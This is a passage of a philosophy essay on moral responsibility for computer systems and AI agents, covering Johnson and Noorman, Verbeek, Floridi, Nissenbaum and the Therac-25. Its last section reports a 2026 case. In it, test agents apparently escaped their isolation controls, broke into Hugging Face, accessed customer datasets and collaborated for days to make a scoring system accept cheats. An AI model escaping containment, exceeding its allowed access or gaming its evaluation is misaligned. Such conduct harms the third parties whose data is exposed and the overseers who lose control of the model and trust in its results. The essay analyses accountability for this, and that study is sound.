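The objection is fair to the 2006 article, in which Johnson wrote that morality makes sense only because human action has a mysterious, non-deterministic side. It is only partly fair to the 2014 chapter, in which Johnson and Noorman acknowledged that philosophers still argue over whether humans are free, and declined to discuss whether autonomy has a reductive explanation. But they also placed intentional human behaviour outside the ordinary realm of material causality, which few compatibilists, who think that freedom and determinism can both be true, would accept.

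Johnson and Noorman defended human responsibility in a way that doesn't require free will. They pointed out that people behave differently when they expect others to hold them to account, whether or not we justify the practice on utilitarian grounds. An engineer who expects to have to explain a failure will probably test more carefully, even if prior causes determine everything she does. Brey describes a similar position as the consequentialist view of praise and blame, as opposed to the view that people deserve them.

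The defence gives us a reason to keep holding people responsible, but it doesn't show that machines lack moral autonomy. If responding to praise and blame were enough for responsibility, a language model that developers train by rewarding good answers might seem to qualify too. Unlike the model, the engineer can understand what others expect of her and dispute whether she deserves the blame.

### Agents with open-ended tasks

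The claim that artefacts follow well-defined rules is plausible for clocks and traffic lights, but much less so for agents built on language models, which people now give open-ended tasks. Suppose someone asks such an agent to organise a conference for fifty people within a budget. The agent has to find a venue, write to speakers and decide what to do when one cancels. The person has given it no rule for choosing the venue but cares which one it chooses, so in this respect the AI agent is more like the literary agent than the clock.

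*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, describes this kind of arrangement. It distinguishes detailed requests from coarse ones that the delegate must break down for itself, perhaps passing parts of the work to other agents. It defines intelligent delegation as including a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, and the delegate can be a human or an AI system. That contradicts the 2014 chapter, at least in its wording.

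The definition doesn't establish that an AI system can be responsible in Johnson and Noorman's sense, though. Tomašev and colleagues describe how delegation ought to work, with clear roles and monitoring, and one can assign a role to a system that nobody could sensibly blame. They also say that present agents severely lack the capacity to make moral decisions. A more serious difficulty for Johnson and Noorman is that Tomašev and colleagues want agents to challenge an ambiguous request or ask a human to check it. The capacity to renegotiate a task was supposed to help distinguish the literary agent from an artefact. Tomašev and colleagues think current agents may not readily use this capacity, because they tend to go along with whatever the user wants, but engineers can try to correct this.

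Johnson and Noorman's contrast was about how much a delegate has to decide for itself, and two possible defences of the premise fail to restore it. The first is that the rules are still there at a lower level. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* that current systems lack genuine agency partly because they work within rigid, pre-programmed objectives. Developers do fix a great deal in training, but the conference organiser's objective came afterwards, in ordinary language, and the agent worked out the intermediate goals. The second defence is that people set the budget and decide which accounts the agent may use, but an author sets limits for a literary agent too.

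### Resting the argument on answerability

The argument doesn't need that premise if it rests on answerability, meaning that others can demand an explanation from someone and hold that person to it. Johnson and Noorman supplied most of what this version needs when they said that the literary agent can be called upon to explain her decisions and that people do not expect artefacts to account for theirs in the same way. It then doesn't matter how much latitude the conference agent has. If it books a venue with no wheelchair access, the organiser owes the excluded guests an apology and perhaps a refund, and can't meet that obligation by referring them to the software.

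An obvious difficulty is that a language model can produce an explanation, and often an apology, when asked. Brey considered programs that explain their moral deliberations and accept criticism from users. He called them only "quasi-moral agents" because they lack free will and can't feel blame. To avoid the dispute over free will, we need to say what else they lack.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that making a commitment means having a position in a practice in which people assess one another. Others can challenge what you say, sanction you and withdraw your standing, and you bear the consequences. A language model's output enters this practice, but only the people who use it are answerable for it. Fenoglio holds that this remains true however capable the model becomes, because a position in a practice is not a capability that a benchmark could detect.

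Another recent paper, *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), also makes commitment necessary for responsibility, but its account has more in common with Johnson's idea of intending to act. It ties commitment to intrinsic intentionality and free will, and argues that language models can't have it because of the way they generate text one token at a time. That brings back the metaphysical dispute Tollon wanted to avoid. Fenoglio's version suits Johnson and Noorman better because it explains why a more capable agent doesn't automatically take over its user's responsibility.

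But the argument supports a weaker conclusion than Johnson drew in 2006. People create and change positions in social practices, and Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give one to an artificial system. Johnson and Noorman also concede that the status of things can change. So the argument shows that today's artificial agents are not answerable, but not that no machine ever could be. To make a machine answerable, people would need a sanction that mattered to it, not just a form naming it as the responsible party. It is hard to see what sanction could matter to a program that its owner can delete and restore from a copy the next day.

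## Distributed responsibility and why people stay answerable

If a machine can't answer for a harm, we have to look for people who can. With computers there are often many, because designers, testers, managers, sellers and users may each contribute a little to an accident that none of them would have caused alone. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Johnson and Noorman need an answer to it, because insisting that humans are responsible doesn't help much if nobody can say which ones.

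### The problem of many hands

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noorman illustrates the problem with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. Over two years in the 1980s, it gave six patients massive overdoses, which contributed to the deaths of three of them. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who studied the accidents, found no single cause. The software contained errors, nobody had tested it adequately, and the interface was poor. People had also exaggerated the machine's reliability and failed to follow up properly on accident reports.

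One operator testified that the machine often displayed cryptic error messages, most of them unrelated to patient safety. She had got used to ignoring them, so she didn't notice when the machine was about to overdose a patient. If we look only at that moment, the mistake is hers, but she might well have paid attention to fewer and clearer warnings.

Leveson and Turner concluded that it is hard to blame any one person for the Therac-25 overdoses, because each failure might have been harmless without the others. This differs from a responsibility gap, where nobody could adequately foresee or control what the machine did. Several people could have acted differently before the overdoses, and Noorman doesn't think that sharing a fault removes it. It is still hard to work out afterwards who should explain what happened and make amends. The same problem arose after the two 737 MAX airliner crashes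 of 2018 and 2019, where investigators pointed to design errors, human errors, organisational culture and a lack of training.

### Verbeek's composite agents

The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek responds by treating the agent as a composite of person and artefact. He doesn't think an artefact alone has moral agency, but he also thinks moral agency is hardly ever purely human. When someone acts with a tool, he finds three kinds of agency: the user's, the designer's and the tool's. The tool's agency depends on the people who make and use it, but he denies that it can be reduced to theirs. An ultrasound scan, for example, presents a foetus as a possible patient, so parents who see one may face a decision they would not otherwise have had to make. The parents still make the decision, but the scanner has helped to shape it.

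Peterson and Spahn (2010), in *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, reject each of Verbeek's premises. Verbeek holds that artefacts actively shape people's lives, but they reply that only the designers and inventors are active. He also holds that humans and technologies no longer exist separately. They answer that he has shown only that technologies influence what we believe. The Pope also influences people's beliefs, and nobody infers from this that they and the Pope don't exist separately. Verbeek also credits artefacts with a kind of intentionality because, for example, a fountain pen gives writers time to think by slowing them down. Peterson and Spahn object that a path through an Alpine valley also promotes a particular use, though it clearly has no intentions.

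These objections work better against the idea that artefacts are agents on their own than against Verbeek's composite. He agrees that the path alone is not an agent. Peterson and Spahn also concede that we can't always trace an artefact's function back to what its designer intended, which makes it less clear that artefacts are merely passive. They even accept that artefacts can change how we should judge an action. If a terrorist presses a button on a suitcase, it matters a great deal whether the suitcase contains a bomb. That gives Verbeek much of what he wants, since it means that we can't judge actions by intentions alone.

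But this reply doesn't show that "agency" is the right word for what the artefact contributes. Johnson and Noorman read Verbeek's claim that things contribute to moral decisions as very close to a claim about causal efficacy, the least demanding of their three conceptions of agency. If they are right, Verbeek's dispute with Peterson and Spahn is largely about vocabulary. The idea of a composite also leaves open who should have answered to the Therac-25 patients, because a combination of programmer, operator and machine can't apologise or pay compensation unless some of the people in it do.

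### Floridi's distributed moral actions

In papers from 2013 and 2016, Luciano Floridi starts from the harm instead. He points out that actions that are each morally neutral can still hurt someone in combination. Suppose a navigation app sends several hundred drivers a day down the same residential street to save each of them a minute. No driver does anything wrong, but the street becomes dangerous for the children who live there.

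Floridi would evaluate this "distributed moral action" by the harm to the children, whatever the drivers intended. He would then have us find the agents, human or machine, that causally contributed to the harm and adjust their behaviour to prevent more. If those agents are interactive, autonomous and adaptive, the criteria from his earlier paper with Sanders, he is now willing to call them responsible and not merely accountable.

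This approach lets us prevent further harm without first proving that somebody was at fault, though it does little to distinguish between the contributors. In the Therac-25 case, we would have reason to change how the operator responded to error messages and how the manufacturer tested its software. But we can't judge from causal contribution alone whether it would be fair to blame the operator and the manufacturer equally, and the patients could reasonably want to know.

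### People as the anchor

At the end of their 2014 chapter, Johnson and Noorman consider extending moral agency to a whole sociotechnical system. When one person shoots another, we could say that the agent was the killer together with the gun, or even include the manufacturer, the seller and the policymakers who allowed the sale. They worry that responsibility might then be "everywhere and nowhere". They propose to hold people responsible for the artefacts they make and for the limits within which artefacts may operate, and to use this as an anchor when deciding how to distribute responsibility. They admit that this may look conservative.

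An anchor rules out the conclusion that the machine or the system is responsible and no person is, but it doesn't determine how much responsibility each person has. For the navigation app, Floridi would have us change the routing, but someone at the company has to decide how many extra minutes of driving a safer street is worth. As with the hospital machine, we shouldn't stop at correcting the app.

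On Johnson and Noorman's account, even if the company could not have known about the danger, its staff can still be held responsible in the sense of being given duties for the future. Noorman discusses a proposal of this kind by Donald Gotterbarn, a specialist in computer ethics. He describes a programmer who wrote code to move an X-ray device up and down a pole without considering that a patient might be underneath. The device later crushed one. Gotterbarn argues that computing professionals have a "positive responsibility" to think about such possibilities, whether or not anyone will hold them to account afterwards.

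Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, offers the best answer to the worry about "everywhere and nowhere". In the 1990s she called for a culture of accountability, in which everyone connected to an outcome has to answer for it. Floridi and Sanders use the word differently, calling a program accountable if people can correct or delete it. Nissenbaum also distinguishes accountability from liability, which is a search for someone to blame and to pay. Once that person is found, everyone else is excused, so they all have a reason to blame one another. With accountability, one person's answer doesn't excuse the others. If the Therac-25's programmer explains the error in the code, a manager still has to explain why nobody caught it.

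Nissenbaum thought that society was moving in the opposite direction, and she identified four barriers to accountability:

- many people contribute to each outcome;
- people accept bugs as an inevitable part of large programs;
- they blame the computer;
- companies claim ownership of software but disclaim responsibility for it, often in the licence agreement.

Calling programs moral agents could make it more acceptable to blame the computer. But Nissenbaum's demand needs a limit. Noorman asks whether phone manufacturers should have anticipated that people would use their products in roadside bombs, and I think expecting that of them would be harsh.

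People who want to keep humans responsible can also blame the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher on automation, calls this the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The public and the media tend to blame an accident on the nearest operator, such as a pilot, even if that person had little control over the system. The Therac-25 operator would have been easy to blame. A company could even station an employee beside a machine mainly to have somebody to blame.

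Johnson and Noorman's anchor partly protects against this, because the people who make artefacts and set their limits are usually further up the chain. It would be safer to add explicitly that a person's responsibility should depend on what she could know and control. They came close to saying so in their paper on principles for artificial agents, where they wrote that a drone operator must be in a position to exercise responsibility, for example by being able to understand what the aircraft is doing.

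### Responsibility as a practice

Noorman's own contribution is to explain how people settle such questions through "responsibility practices", the established ways in which they assign duties, demand explanations, and blame or punish. Some are laws and written procedures, while others are informal, as when a new engineer gradually learns what her colleagues expect of her. In *Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies*, she examined how people in the US armed forces renegotiated their practices when drones arrived. Pilots had to learn new skills and commanders had to develop new strategies, so they also had to work out again who was responsible to whom, and for what. People negotiate what the technology should do as well as how to assign responsibility for it. On this account, a drone's technical features do not by themselves determine who is responsible for what it does.

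Her joint paper with Johnson on military robots applies the same idea to the word "autonomous". They argue that the questions about responsibility change significantly once we see how designers understand autonomy and build it into a particular robot. A drone may count as autonomous because it can take off, land and fly between set points without help in normal conditions, even if an operator has to watch it in case conditions become abnormal. Someone who hears only that the drone is autonomous could easily conclude that nobody is in charge of it. In *AI and responsibility*, a conference talk in Tilburg, Noorman (2019) applied the practice approach to AI more generally.

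The philosopher Sven Nyholm reaches a similar conclusion in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018). Engineers and officers put military robots on the battlefield to help with what they are doing, so Nyholm thinks some of these people are responsible and the question is which of them bears the most responsibility. He allows that there might be a real responsibility gap if a robot magically appeared on a battlefield and joined in the fighting.

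A weakness of the practice approach is that some people negotiate from a stronger position than others. Suppose a manufacturer and an air force agree that the pilot will take the blame whenever a drone malfunctions. If responsibility is simply the outcome of negotiation, the pilot is responsible, and Elish's complaint makes no sense. Noorman can avoid this by saying that some outcomes are unfair, for instance because the pilot had no control. But that standard has to come from outside the negotiation, so practices can't fully explain when it is right to hold someone responsible, though they do better at explaining how people come to do so.

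Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, also focus on practices, but they put the question of fairness first. They argue that philosophers debating whether machines can be moral agents often use the term in different senses and offer little practical guidance. They would ask instead how far artificial systems *should* take part in practices where we normally treat the participants as responsible. They think we could discuss this without the term "moral agent".

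Behdadi and Munthe cite Noorman's drone paper as one of several works in which humans negotiate over who will take responsibility for a machine. They object that if nobody agrees to take it, the responsibility gap seems to remain. This objection makes negotiation sound more voluntary than it need be. For Noorman, people also negotiate about how to interpret and ascribe responsibility, and a dispute about this can end with a court imposing responsibility on someone who never agreed to it. Behdadi and Munthe themselves suggest that a state or regulator could enforce an allocation.

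The more important disagreement is over who can share responsibility. Johnson and Noorman decide in advance that the responsible parties are human. Behdadi and Munthe leave open whether we might come to share responsibility with machines that learn, somewhat as we give children more responsibility as they grow up. They admit that this creates a "demarcation problem", because there may be no criterion that excludes all machines and still includes every human who should be included.

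Behdadi and Munthe's proposal also doesn't remove the old question of what machines are. Whether it makes sense to blame a system depends partly on whether it can understand the blame or change because of it. They accept that such capacities can still count as reasons for or against including a machine in a practice. Their proposal changes why we ask about these capacities, which is an improvement because we can then say which ones matter for which practice.

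### The OpenAI agents and Hugging Face

A 2026 case shows how Johnson and Noorman's position might apply to AI agents, though the application is not Noorman's. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks got past the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets and seemed to be looking for the answers to a test.

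Investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave a somewhat different explanation, summarised in Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had worked together for days to get the test's scoring system to accept cheats. OpenAI could prevent a repeat by protecting the answers better if the agents were after the answers, but if they were trying to fool the scoring system, it would also need to look at how it scores and trains them.

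Explaining the agents' behaviour by their motives is therefore useful, and METR wants companies to do it routinely. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR has urged them to ask what "motives" lay behind serious incidents and how training and deployment gave rise to them. Answering the second question means examining people's decisions. Noorman describes a similar step in the work of Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who call it tracing. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but we can trace the accident back to an earlier decision to drink too much. In the same way, people at OpenAI may not have controlled the agents during the attack, but they had decided to run the tests and chosen how to isolate and monitor them.

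On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. Xinhua reports that he alleges OpenAI tested its models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. He also alleges that it acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". If the allegations are true and enough of the incidents came before the attack, they support that claim, because a company whose agents keep escaping its control can expect another escape even if it can't predict the target.

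The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it is working on the problem and that the case targets something "every major AI lab" faces. That may show that the problem is hard to solve, but labs should expect a problem they all have, and using this as an excuse resembles the acceptance of bugs that Nissenbaum criticised.

Suing the company keeps the blame from falling on whichever engineer was on duty. It doesn't settle how to distribute responsibility inside OpenAI, and Nissenbaum would still want the people who designed, approved and monitored the tests to answer for their parts. California is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be only $400,000, though it could count them differently. The state also wants court orders requiring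 OpenAI to change its practices, which may therefore do more than the penalties to prevent another attack.

The case also shows that people can't hold a company answerable unless someone has the power to demand answers. The METR and Redwood investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and the company could redact their report, though they stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they noted (reprinted in beSpacific, 2026). The attorney general could issue a subpoena, but *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports his allegation that OpenAI still refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. If so, OpenAI literally failed to answer, whatever its fault for the attack itself.

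Johnson and Noorman can hold this view without denying that the agents had motives. If a frightened dog bites a visitor, its fear explains the bite, but its owner has to answer for it if she knew that the dog bites when frightened. The dog's fear can be real without making the dog responsible. Likewise, the agents' motives could be more than a metaphor, and people would still have to answer for the conditions in which the agents ran.

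But if a person had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on a test, we would blame that person for doing it deliberately. California reportedly alleges that OpenAI was careless and deceptive, not that anyone there chose to attack Hugging Face. So even if the state wins, nobody will have answered for a deliberate break-in. Most people accept the same result for dogs, but it may be harder to accept for agents that can plan together for days.
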